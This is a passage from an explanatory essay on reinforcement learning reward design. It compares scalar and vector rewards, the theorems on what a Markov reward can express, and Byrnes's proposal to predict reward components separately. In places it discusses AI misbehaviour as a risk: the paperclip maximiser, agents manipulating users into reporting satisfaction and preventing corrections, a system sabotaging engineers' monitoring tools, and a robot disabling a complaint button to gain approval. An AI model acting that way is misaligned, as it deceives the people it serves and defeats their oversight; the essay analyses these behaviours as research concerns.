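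Another claimed benefit is that the agent can explain its choices. An agent with separate predictions of time and collision risk could report that it went left because this halved the chance of hitting someone, though it took a few seconds longer, while an agent with one prediction can report only that left scored higher. An engineer could get the same report by adding separate predictors to an agent that learns from a scalar reward and using them only for explanation. Those predictors would need separate measurements, so the benefit supports Vamplew and colleagues' position on what to record, but not their position on what to maximise.

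The reply also calls for agents that can recognise trade-offs they have never faced. In its example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should notice that it is unsure what people want and hand the decision to a person, or shut down safely if it can't reach anyone. A vector reward makes it easier to identify which trade-off is unfamiliar, but the reply acknowledges that the system also needs probabilistic methods to notice the uncertainty.

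The most serious charge is that maximising one simple reward is dangerous. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. They object that Silver and colleagues treat the pebble collector's resourcefulness as a strength and call for the development of AGI without acknowledging the risk. The criticism is fair, because if almost any reward can produce great ability, as *Reward is enough* suggests, then a badly chosen reward can produce a very able agent with a bad goal.

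A second number does not remove this danger, though. An agent that maximises pebbles plus half a safety score will accept any amount of harm for enough pebbles. Any limit on its behaviour depends on the shape of its utility function, and a scalar reward can set limits too. For example, the designer could give +1 for each of the first 100 pebbles and nothing after that. Vamplew and colleagues themselves mention satisficing, or aiming for a good enough result, as another approach that safety researchers favour.

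Vector rewards also don't protect against a forgotten objective. Vamplew and colleagues describe software agents that store and trade the green energy that households generate. Such an agent might submit bluff bids because bluffing saves its household money. A designer can add an honesty objective to the vector or subtract a penalty from the scalar, but only if they foresee the bluffing.

### Inside or outside the agent

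The forum post concedes that a multi-objective agent also turns its vector into one number. In scalar reinforcement learning, however, someone combines the objectives before the agent receives the reward. In the approach that Vamplew and colleagues recommend, the agent receives the vector, learns to predict the return on each objective, and then applies the utility function itself. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert write in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that one focus of research in the field is how to combine the values into one number.

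The location makes little difference with a fixed weighted sum, but with a non-linear function the forum post identifies several problems for the scalar agent. One is that it has to wait until the end of the episode for any reward, because a total that has passed a threshold may later fall below it. Learning from such rare rewards is slow. But the engineer could avoid the wait by rewarding the agent after each step with the change in the utility of the totals so far. Suppose utility is the smaller of two totals. If the totals go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 3), the agent receives 0 and then 3. If a mishap then reduces them to (3, 1), it receives −2. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the final totals, here 1.

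A harder problem is that the agent still needs the running totals in its state. Vamplew and colleagues ask why an agent that already has this information should not learn from it directly. When the totals are in the state, the scalar reward is the training signal and the policy takes a vector of past rewards as input. Some of the dispute over scalar or vector reward is therefore about whether the vector serves as a training signal or as an input to the policy.

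The scalar agent also cannot optimise the utility of average returns (SER), because it receives a reward already calculated from each single episode. This limit remains even if the agent has unlimited time to learn.

After the concession, Vamplew and colleagues still have a case wherever the utility function is unknown, likely to change, or meant to apply to averages. They also have practical arguments about learning speed and explanation. None of this refutes the claim that a scalar reward could produce intelligence. The forum post accepts this for learning speed, since the hypothesis makes no claim about efficiency.

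### The side-effect experiments

The forum post also draws on its authors' own experiments with agents that avoid side effects. For some problems, a single-objective agent was much harder and slower to tune for safe behaviour than a multi-objective one. The post attributes this to the highly non-linear relationship between the weights and the resulting behaviour. Deep Sea Treasure is an extreme example. As an engineer gradually raises the penalty per step, the agent keeps going to the furthest treasure, then suddenly switches to the nearest.

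The post gives no figures, but it probably refers to Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Their agents had one reward for the task and another for leaving the environment undisturbed, and chose actions by several rules based on lexicographic ordering. The experimenters compared these agents with an ordinary single-objective Q-learning agent, using a separate performance function that scored the behaviour they actually wanted.

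The second reward is potential-based, meaning that each state has a score and the agent receives the change in score at each step. Suppose the score falls by 1 for every object out of place. Knocking over a vase then earns −1 and standing it up again earns +1, so damage that the agent repairs gives a net reward of zero. Without discounting, the running total depends only on the first state and the current one, so the agent does not need the total as an extra input. This avoids one of the drawbacks of non-linear utility functions.

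*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) uses modified versions of four of the test environments. In two of them, the agent has to deliver two bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on a tile along the way. In one version it can pick the bottle up again, and in the other the bottle breaks. The third resembles the puzzle game Sokoban, with a box between the agent and its goal. The agent can quickly push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take longer and push it aside reversibly. The fourth is called Doors.

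This is thin evidence for vectors over scalars. The tasks are tiny, and the people comparing the methods advocated one of them. The result also depends on which reward the single-objective agent received. If it received only the task reward, it had no information about side effects, and its failures would not be evidence about vectors. In a fair test, the agent would receive a weighted sum of both rewards, and the testers would count how many training runs an engineer needs to find safe weights.

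The same experiments showed a weakness in the multi-objective agents. Their predictions are noisy, and a non-linear rule can turn a small error into a different choice. If the rule allows side effects down to −1, an action with a prediction of −0.99 passes and one with −1.01 fails, even if the second is much better at the task. A weighted sum would treat the two side effects as almost equal. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* also examines the problem of noisy estimates.

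Smith and colleagues tried a smoother rule than a threshold. It transforms the prediction for each objective and then adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Under the smoother rule, each extra unit of gain adds less to the score and each extra unit of loss subtracts more. Suppose one action has predictions of 10 for the task and −2 for safety, and another has 3 and 0. Adding the predictions gives the first action 8 and the second 3, so the first ranks higher. The smoother rule gives the first 2.4 − 6.4 = −4.0 and the second 1.4 + 0 = 1.4, so the second ranks higher. Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated this 100 times. On the breakable-bottles task, agents using the smoother rule learned faster than those using the thresholded one.

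Both agents received vectors, so the experiment compares ways to combine their components. Smith and colleagues applied the rule to predictions when the agent chose an action, but they note that a designer could apply it to each reward as it arrives. The designer could then add up the transformed rewards and give the agent a single number, although the preferences would change. Two separate safety losses of 1 would each carry a penalty of 1.7, or 3.4 together, while a predicted total loss of 2 carries a penalty of 6.4.

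### Internal rewards and separate channels

An agent with one external reward might also develop several internal ones. Vamplew and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using evolution as the example. Natural selection has a single criterion, reproductive success, but it produced animals with hunger, thirst and a need for company. Internal rewards can also speed up learning. An animal that enjoys the taste of a nutrient gets its reward immediately, before the nutrient improves its health. Silver and colleagues likewise allow for an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal but serves it.

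Vamplew and colleagues answer that a computational agent would have to modify its own internal structure to do this, so it is more practical to build in several objectives from the start. The first part of this answer may overstate the difficulty, since a neural network can learn to represent distance and collision risk separately through ordinary parameter updates. But if the training reward always combines them in the same way, training does little to teach the network how to trade them off under other preferences. A designer who knows those preferences may change can do better by providing the scores separately.

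A reader of the forum post asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. The reply repeated the arguments about specification, trade-offs and changing values. It added that designers could encode several ethical systems as rules, treat each system as a separate objective, and have the agent look for the best compromise when the systems conflict. This is a useful application, but it is what one would expect from several channels, and choosing the compromise still requires a utility function.

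Another commenter argued that *Reward is enough* explains too much, because its arguments would support a "physics-is-enough" hypothesis equally well if "physics" replaced "reward" throughout. The commenter thought the paper neglects the most important question for safety, which is what the reward signals should contain. Replacing a scalar reward with a vector does not answer that question either.

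Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that vector methods also require more computation, especially compared with a weighted sum. They estimate that multi-objective work makes up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research, so its algorithms have had less tuning. Learning many policies at once can justify the extra computation if preferences change often, but the extra policies have no use in a task with one stable goal.

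### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject of reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay arguing that AI systems should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world instead of from human data. The reward would come from measured quantities such as costs, exam results or energy use. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. A neural network would choose the relevant signals and combine them into a scalar reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the network over time.

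This design starts with many numbers but still combines them into one before they reach the agent. It partly meets the objection about changing goals, because the weights are no longer fixed. The essay discusses the paperclip maximiser and suggests that signs of human concern could change the reward before production became excessive. But when the network changes how it combines the signals, the agent still has to discover the consequences through new rewards, which causes the delay that Vamplew and colleagues had warned about.

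Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that rewards of this kind would produce agents that are indifferent to human welfare and willing to deceive people whenever they could get away with it. If user satisfaction feeds into the reward, for example, a capable agent can gain by manipulating the user into reporting satisfaction. User corrections are then a poor safeguard, because the agent has a reason to influence or prevent them. Giving the agent separate rewards for heart rate, sleep and satisfaction would not solve this, because it could gain by falsifying any of the three.

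## What one number can and cannot express

Both sides of the dispute over "Reward is Enough" made claims about what a single reward can represent, mostly without proof. Since 2021, several groups have proved theorems on the question. Some of the results seem to support scalar reward and others seem to count against it, largely because "express a goal" can mean different things.

### Picking one policy or ranking them all

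In the weakest sense, a reward expresses a goal if maximising it produces the right behaviour, and one number is almost always enough for that. Suppose the hospital has a rulebook that gives the robot one action for every state. If the robot earns 1 for taking the rulebook's action and 0 otherwise, following the rulebook is its best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a scalar Markov reward can make any policy optimal if the policy always takes the same action in a given state. This helps the hospital little, because anyone who can write the whole rulebook doesn't need to train the robot.

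In the strongest sense, the reward has to rank all policies, including the bad ones, in the order the designer would. Skalse and Abate prefer this sense because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. The robot will probably end up with one of many imperfect policies, and the rulebook reward ranks those poorly because the robot loses as much reward for breaking one rule by pausing in a corridor as for breaking one by hitting a patient.

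*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also studies an intermediate sense in which a reward can express a task. A designer, Alice, trains an agent, Bob, by choosing his reward, and her task is a set of acceptable policies. The reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return and every other policy gets less.

### Two tasks with no Markov reward

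Alice cannot always find a reward function that separates the policies she accepts from those she rejects. In the first counterexample from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in their action in a state that Bob never reaches. Alice accepts one and rejects the other, but both earn the same reward under every reward function.

The second counterexample is more interesting. Bob has two actions in each of two states, and Alice wants him to take a different action in each. For instance, suppose the robot shuttles between the pharmacy and a ward, taking the left or right lift each time, and the hospital wants it to use one lift on the way out and the other on the way back. Write P for the discounted reward that the robot collects over time for its choice at the pharmacy, and W for the same at the ward. The four policies have these returns:

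| Lift at the pharmacy | Lift at the ward | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | P(left) + W(right) | Yes |
| Right | Left | P(right) + W(left) | Yes |
| Left | Left | P(left) + W(left) | No |
| Right | Right | P(right) + W(right) | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so whatever rewards the hospital chooses, the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. A similar difficulty arises when an agent on a grid is told to pick any direction and always move that way.

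This failure comes more from the Markov condition than from using a single number. If the state includes the last lift the robot used, the hospital can solve the problem by giving a reward of 1 for every switch. The first counterexample can't be fixed this way, but it is hard to see why Alice should care about something that never happens.

To find out how common these failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random sets, so these proportions are weak evidence about how often a designer would find no suitable reward. Abel and colleagues claim only that some finite environments have an inexpressible task, but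 *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates their theorem as if all did. An environment with a single state has no such task, since Alice can reward the acceptable actions.

Abel and colleagues (2021) also give an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward. It computes how often each acceptable policy takes each action in each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and then solves for rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead. If no such rewards exist, it reports that. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment, which matters because Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

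### The conditions a goal must meet

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which a scalar Markov reward can express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. Four of the conditions are axioms from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

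- Completeness: for any two gambles, the goal either ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

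Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility u, such that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher average utility. Here an outcome is a whole history, so the theorem gives one number per history, but a learner needs one per step. A designer could reward each step with the change in u it causes, but that change may depend on everything that happened before.

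A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Let t be one step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·A be the history in which t comes first and A follows. The axiom requires these two gambles to be equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

When γ(t) is 1, both are fair coin tosses between A and B, with the step t before A in one and before B in the other. The axiom then requires indifference to which future is delayed. In general, it means that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in u between them by γ(t). Suppose u(A) = 6, u(B) = 2, γ(t) = 0.9 and the step has a reward of −1. Then u(t·A) = −1 + 5.4 = 4.4 and u(t·B) = −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, so the difference shrinks from 4 to 3.6.

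Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the latest step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is the history that follows and an empty history has a utility of 0. Applied step after step, this gives the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can vary. It can be 0 at the end of an episode, or 1 throughout for an undiscounted total. To compare two policies, Bowling and colleagues ask which one has the better histories from some length onwards, so early fluctuations do not matter.

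The theorem reduces Sutton's hypothesis to the question of whether all reasonable goals satisfy five axioms, without confirming or refuting it. It also shows why Alice's two tasks cause problems. In one, the policies differ only in an unreachable state, so they produce identical histories, and a goal defined on histories cannot prefer either. The lift task violates the fifth axiom because the value of taking the left lift depends on which lift the robot took before.

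In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had used a simpler fifth axiom, that the past should not affect how one ranks possible futures. It leads to almost the same formula, but the multiplier can be greater than 1, so a step may make everything after it matter more.

### Whose observations the goal concerns

Sutton's phrase "received scalar signal" doesn't specify where the signal comes from. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, where the preferences concern the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent can calculate the reward from what it observes. With objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations and supplies the reward from outside. The designer may know things that the agent does not, as when a nurse notices that the robot has woken a patient behind a closed door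 but the robot's camera shows only the door.

The five axioms work the same way in both cases, but in the second they apply to the designer's histories. The designer also discounts each reward before sending it, so with γ = 0.9 a reward on the tenth step is sent at about 39% of its original value. An objective goal can therefore satisfy every axiom and still be hard to pursue. The nurse's score may be Markov given what she knows, but a policy whose only input is the camera image cannot distinguish rooms with sleeping patients from other rooms.

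Bowling and colleagues use the distinction to handle goals that involve risk. In their example, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. The goal is a high average return, with a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average return of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of 1, with no variance. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it has a record of the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing information to the state.

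That is enough to make the best policy optimal, but not to reproduce the whole ranking, because a variance penalty also breaks independence. With a penalty of 4, a certain return of 1 scores 1 and a certain return of 0 scores 0. Mixing each equally with a certain return of 0 gives the first an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5, while the second still scores 0. This reverses their order, and adding information to the state cannot prevent the reversal.

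### Why only weighted sums reduce to a scalar

Skalse and Abate apply the strongest sense of "express" to tasks with several rewards. Given k reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their k average returns, they ask whether a single reward function could produce the same ranking with the same environment, states and discount. They prove that this is possible only if the rule ranks policies in the same order as a weighted sum of the returns, in which case the reward w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a) produces that ranking.

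Under a scalar reward, a mixture of two policies always scores between them, or the same as both if they tie. Suppose instead that a worst-case rule ranks policies by the smaller of their two average returns. In the earlier example, the policies returning (10, 0) and (0, 10) each score 0 under this rule, but a coin flip between them scores 5. No scalar reward can therefore reproduce the rule's ranking.

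A scalar reward also cannot express a lexicographic rule, but for a different reason. For example, a rule might put safety first and use speed only to break ties. It would rank three policies with (safety, speed) returns of (1, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0) in that order. It would also prefer a mixture of the first and third policies to the second, however small the first policy's share, because the mixture is slightly safer. Under a scalar reward, the mixture's score would approach the third policy's as that share shrinks, and would eventually fall below the second's.

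Skalse and Abate give results for four rules, each with a few exceptions where the extra rewards make no real difference:

| Rule | How it ranks two policies | When one scalar Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | The higher first return wins, and later returns break ties | Apart from rewards that never distinguish policies, all the rewards rank policies in the same order or its exact reverse |
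| Worst case | The higher smallest return wins | The same reward has the smallest return under every policy |
| Count of thresholds | The policy that reaches more of its thresholds wins | For each threshold, either every policy reaches it or none does |
| One threshold, then maximise | Below the threshold, the first return decides; once both policies reach it, the second return does | No policy gets above the threshold, none falls below it, or both rewards rank policies identically |

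The theorem is about complete rankings, but an engineer may need to rank only a few known policies. If the robot will only ever follow one of these, a large enough weight on safety can imitate a lexicographic rule. Suppose any two of the policies either tie on safety or differ by at least 0.01, and their speeds never differ by more than 10. A safety weight above 1,000 then puts them in the right order. The theorem still holds because it also covers randomised policies, whose safety scores can be arbitrarily close.

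A weighted sum of the existing rewards is only one kind of scalar reward. In Deep Sea Treasure, no weighted sum of time and treasure leads the submarine to the treasure worth 74, but a new scalar reward given only at that treasure would. The engineer would have to choose the treasure in advance, though, and the new reward would give no useful information about the other nine. It also matters whether the states must stay the same, because a non-linear rule for scoring single episodes can often become a scalar reward once the state includes the running totals.

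A goal that no fixed scalar reward can express may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate suggest training the agent by following the gradient of the rule that scores its returns, provided the rule is smooth. Suppose the rule multiplies the average returns on speed and safety, currently 7 and 6. A small gain in speed then raises the score by 6 times its size, and a small gain in safety raises it by 7 times its size. If training moves the returns to 10 and 1, the weight on speed becomes 1 and the weight on safety becomes 10. Each update still combines the two rewards into one number, but the weights change with the agent's performance.

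Extra reward components do not help with every goal. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing a robot to always be able to return to its starting point. This instruction concerns what the robot could do, even if it never does it. If the building's layout is fully known, an ordinary reward can penalise every place with no way back. Those places differ between buildings, though, and they prove that no single reward works in every building. A second reward that also depended only on states and actions would have the same limitation.

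### What several rewards with minimum levels can do

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) returned to Alice's sets of acceptable policies and gave her a vector reward. Each component has a minimum return, and a policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum. Miura does not combine the components into a single score, and all acceptable policies count equally.

Miura's condition depends on how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A suitable vector reward exists if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same frequencies as some mixture of acceptable ones. If every policy is deterministic, the condition requires only that no acceptable policy has the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. This rules out Alice's unreachable-state task but allows the lift task.

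Miura solves the two-state task with two rewards, and the same rewards work for the lifts. The robot earns (0, 0) for taking the left lift and (1, −1) for taking the right. Its discounted returns must be at least 2 and −8, with γ = 0.9. A robot that always takes the left lift gets a first return of 0, which is too low. One that always takes the right lift gets (10, −10), and −10 is below the second minimum. A robot that takes the right lift in only one direction gets about (5.3, −5.3) or (4.7, −4.7), depending on the direction, and both meet the minimums.

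The second reward is the first with its sign changed, so the hospital measures only how often the robot takes the right lift. The two minimums require that measurement to be between 2 and 8. A scalar maximiser lacked the upper limit, which a designer could impose on a single measured quantity. The limits also apply only to averages. A robot that tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to take the left or the right lift throughout averages 5 and meets both limits, though it never does what the hospital wants.

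The number of components can also grow large, since Miura's proof uses up to one for each unacceptable policy. An environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. One component can often exclude many of them at once, but Miura gives no algorithm for finding a small set of components, so the proof gives an engineer little help in designing a reward vector.

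### A limit on an average

In engineering, a common goal with two rewards is to maximise one while keeping the average of the other above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can break the independence axiom. A simpler example than theirs has the robot making as many extra deliveries as possible while its average noise stays within a limit. The first reward, r₁, counts extra deliveries per day, and r₂ measures how far the noise is below the limit, so the average of r₂ must be at least 0. The robot has three routines:

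| Routine | Deliveries, r₁ | Room below the noise limit, r₂ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

A is preferred to B because B exceeds the noise limit. When each is mixed equally with C, both mixtures are within the limit, and the one with B is preferred because it makes more deliveries. This reversal violates independence, so by the theorem, no scalar Markov reward can reproduce these preferences.

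Continuity fails as well. Suppose a fourth routine, D, returns (0, 0). The hospital prefers A to D and D to B. Mixing even a little B into A puts the mixture over the limit and makes it worse than D, so no mixture of A and B is exactly as good as D.

One reaction is that the hospital's goal is irrational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining a coin that has landed but is still covered. If it came up heads, the robot will run C whatever the hospital chooses, so the choice makes no difference. If it came up tails, the robot will run A or B, and the hospital prefers A. The hospital should therefore choose A without looking. If it chose B, it would want to change its mind on seeing tails.

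The argument is convincing for a single toss, because a quiet day that might have happened does not make the corridor any quieter for the patients who are there. It is much less convincing if the robot tosses the coin every morning. Over a year the quiet days do happen, and using them to offset noisy ones is a sensible way to plan. On this view the axiom is too strong, because the worth of a noisy day depends on what happens on the other days.

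A defender of the axiom can accept this and treat the whole year as the outcome. The hospital could score a year by its deliveries if the total noise was within the limit, and give it a very low score otherwise. Gambles between years would then satisfy independence. The robot would have to track the year's noise so far as part of its state, but it could learn from a single reward. This seems closer to what most people want from a limit on an average. A scalar still can't express a limit on the average across possible futures, only one of which will happen, but it would be strange for a hospital to care about that average.

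*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses biology to argue against the independence axiom. It grants that having several drives does not defeat the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and weights that change with circumstances can depend on the state. It argues that independence fails because animals need enough of each thing rather than as much as possible, and a safe option can make up for an unsafe one when that requirement applies to averages. But an animal's needs do not apply to averages across possible futures. Surplus water in half of its futures does not help it in the half where it dies of thirst. A utility that depends on how much water the animal actually gets would satisfy independence and still stop increasing once the animal has enough.

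### Giving up an axiom

People's choices often violate independence. In the economist Maurice Allais's paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by nothing in both, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence by distinguishing people's behaviour from the goals they would state. That is fair where people regret their choices on reflection, but some people who understand the paradox stand by theirs.

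*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also cites Allais, but puts more weight on completeness. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it cannot simply be greater. If some pairs of outcomes are like this, a scalar reward forces a comparison that the goal does not contain. Counting the outcomes as equal would not solve the problem, because a slight improvement to either would then make it the better one, while someone torn between a policy that promotes justice and one that promotes happiness might stay torn after such an improvement.

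A vector reward can represent such a goal directly by leaving policies on the Pareto front unranked, although the robot still needs some way to choose among them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude that designers should know which axioms they accept when they write down a reward, and should stay open to other ways of describing goals.

Dropping continuity has the clearest mathematical consequence. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still have utilities, but these may be lists of numbers compared in strict order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to agents that act over many steps. It shows that two numbers are necessary when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. If preferences are otherwise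 well behaved, the first number must track the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second the expected reward given that the agent avoids it. The result supports Vamplew and colleagues' point about strict priorities by proving when it applies.

As in ordinary reinforcement learning, these agents have a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point, under a mild condition on discounting. If an agent must instead keep an average within a limit, its best policy may have to act at random and may change with the starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the axioms, because strict priorities violate only continuity, while limits on averages also violate independence.

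Strict priority is a demanding goal. If the robot has a one in a million chance of injuring someone when it makes deliveries and a slightly smaller chance when it stays at its charger, it will never leave the charger. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that rule out all trade-offs may be uncommon, and that a scalar reward may be enough for a specific task when the designer knows the environment and it does not change.

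Expressiveness is only one reason to choose a form of reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to specify an objective, including scalar rewards, several kinds of vector objective and formulas in temporal logic, which can state requirements such as "always" and "eventually". They found none that was both highly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current methods. Abel and Ho point out that goals with nearly the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to act on. Eating out less and cooking at home more lead to much the same behaviour, but planning one dish is easier than listing every restaurant to avoid. Similarly, an agent may learn a goal more easily from several numbers even when one number could express it.

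## Predicting each reward separately: a safety proposal and the brain

Keeping rewards separate can be useful even when the goal is just their sum, which a single number can express. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Steven Byrnes (2021) proposed doing this to make powerful future AI systems easier to inspect and correct. He called the post a brainstorm and had not tested the design.

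One of Byrnes's two complaints about the ordinary value function is that its predictions reveal almost nothing about what a system is trying to do. Suppose engineers notice that a system gives a high value to some thought about its own thinking. The thought might be a harmless improvement or a step in a plan to sabotage the engineers' monitoring tools, and the value could be the same in both cases.

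He also complains that a value function takes time to catch up when someone changes the reward. He imagines an alien that removes a person's desire to be admired. The person now feels nothing when everyone laughs at their jokes, and after a few repeats they stop telling them. But if they had become a football fan only because it helped them fit in, they might go on watching for months. Temporal-difference learning has a similar delay because it corrects each prediction using the next one, so a change in the final reward works its way back about one step per episode. With a step size of 0.1, even the prediction just before the reward takes 22 visits to lose 90% of its old value. Byrnes wants changes to the reward to take effect at once, the way a car's wheels turn as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

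### How the design works

Byrnes assumes that the total reward is a sum of components that mean something to the programmers, such as staff approval and progress on a task. In his design, the learner receives them separately and keeps a value prediction for each component i:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + ηδᵢ

Here δᵢ (delta) is the prediction error for that component. Suppose the hospital robot's old predictions for approval and task are (4, 3), the latest reward is (1, 0), and the predictions for the new state are (5, 4). With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the errors are 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5 for approval and 0 + 3.6 − 3 = 0.6 for the task. The predictions become (4.15, 3.06).

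The system combines the components in two places. When it compares options, it adds up the predictions for each one and picks the option with the highest total. When it trains its policy, which in this design suggests the options, it adds up the errors and uses the total, here 2.1, as an ordinary learner would. Byrnes kept policy learning on the total because he expected that learning a separate policy for each component would require several times as much computation.

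So far, the robot behaves as it would with a scalar reward. A scalar learner would have an old prediction of 7, a reward of 1 and a new prediction of 9, which also gives an error of 2.1. The match is exact for a table of predictions and approximate for a neural network, whose outputs share parameters. Byrnes guessed that predicting each reward separately would add a few percent of overhead, which is roughly consistent with the figures for a network with 40 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,024 units. It has about 1.1 million parameters, and going from 1 output to 20 adds 19,475, or just under 2%.

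Suppose the robot predicts returns of (6, 2) for option X and (1, 5) for option Y, where the first number is approval. The totals are 8 and 6, so it picks X. The engineers then discover that staff approve of the robot mostly when it charms them, so they drop approval from the sum. X now scores 2 and Y scores 5, and the robot picks Y at its next choice without retraining. A scalar learner could not switch this way because it stores only the totals.

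Engineers could also keep approval but give it a smaller weight, and the choice would switch to Y once the weight fell below 0.6. Byrnes also suggests non-linear rules, such as taking the smallest component, so that the system acts only on plans that score well on every component. Non-linear rules would bring back the complications of non-linear utility functions, including the need to track past rewards.

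### What the predictions reveal

With separate predictions, an engineer can see that the robot favors X mainly because it expects approval, however long the chain of events leading to it. Vamplew and colleagues claimed the same benefit for vector rewards. A commenter on the post noted that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had extra prediction outputs that served mostly for diagnosis.

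But knowing which component makes a plan valuable may not reveal what the plan is. Suppose the robot earns approval whenever a day passes without noise complaints. It could drive quietly or disable the button that staff use to complain. Both plans could have the same predicted approval and task rewards. Byrnes's sabotage example has the same problem, since sabotage and an honest improvement look alike if they raise the same components. A component that penalised tampering would distinguish them, but the programmers would have to detect tampering during training to supply that reward.

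Byrnes says he hoped only to make the value function "less than totally useless for interpretability", and predicting each reward separately seems to achieve that.

### What changes at once

Immediate control is also limited because the predictions cover only the old policy, as they did for the robot that had learned only about its brisk policy. Suppose option X takes the robot to a ward where it can either chat with the staff, earning (6, 2), or make more deliveries, earning (0, 7). While approval counted, chatting had a total of 8 and deliveries had 7, so the robot learned a prediction of (6, 2) for X. When the engineers drop approval, the robot compares 2 for X with 5 for Y and picks Y. Its best choice would have been X followed by deliveries, which earns 7 on the task.

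Habits are another difficulty. Byrnes accepts that after such a change the policy would keep suggesting the old options, and the system might sometimes act on them without comparing options. He thinks this is tolerable because an AGI is dangerous mainly when it thinks of clever new plans, which would almost certainly go through the value function. His argument is plausible for new plans, but it is less reassuring about manipulation the system has already practised, which could have become a habit by the time anyone removes the reward for it.

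The policy also limits which options are compared. If it proposes three options at a time and each has a 5% chance of being Y, Y is among them only 14% of the time. And many systems don't compare options when they act. With the policy-gradient methods described earlier, dropping approval from the value function wouldn't change a robot's behaviour until more training changed the policy. Byrnes's design therefore needs a system that uses its predictions each time it decides.

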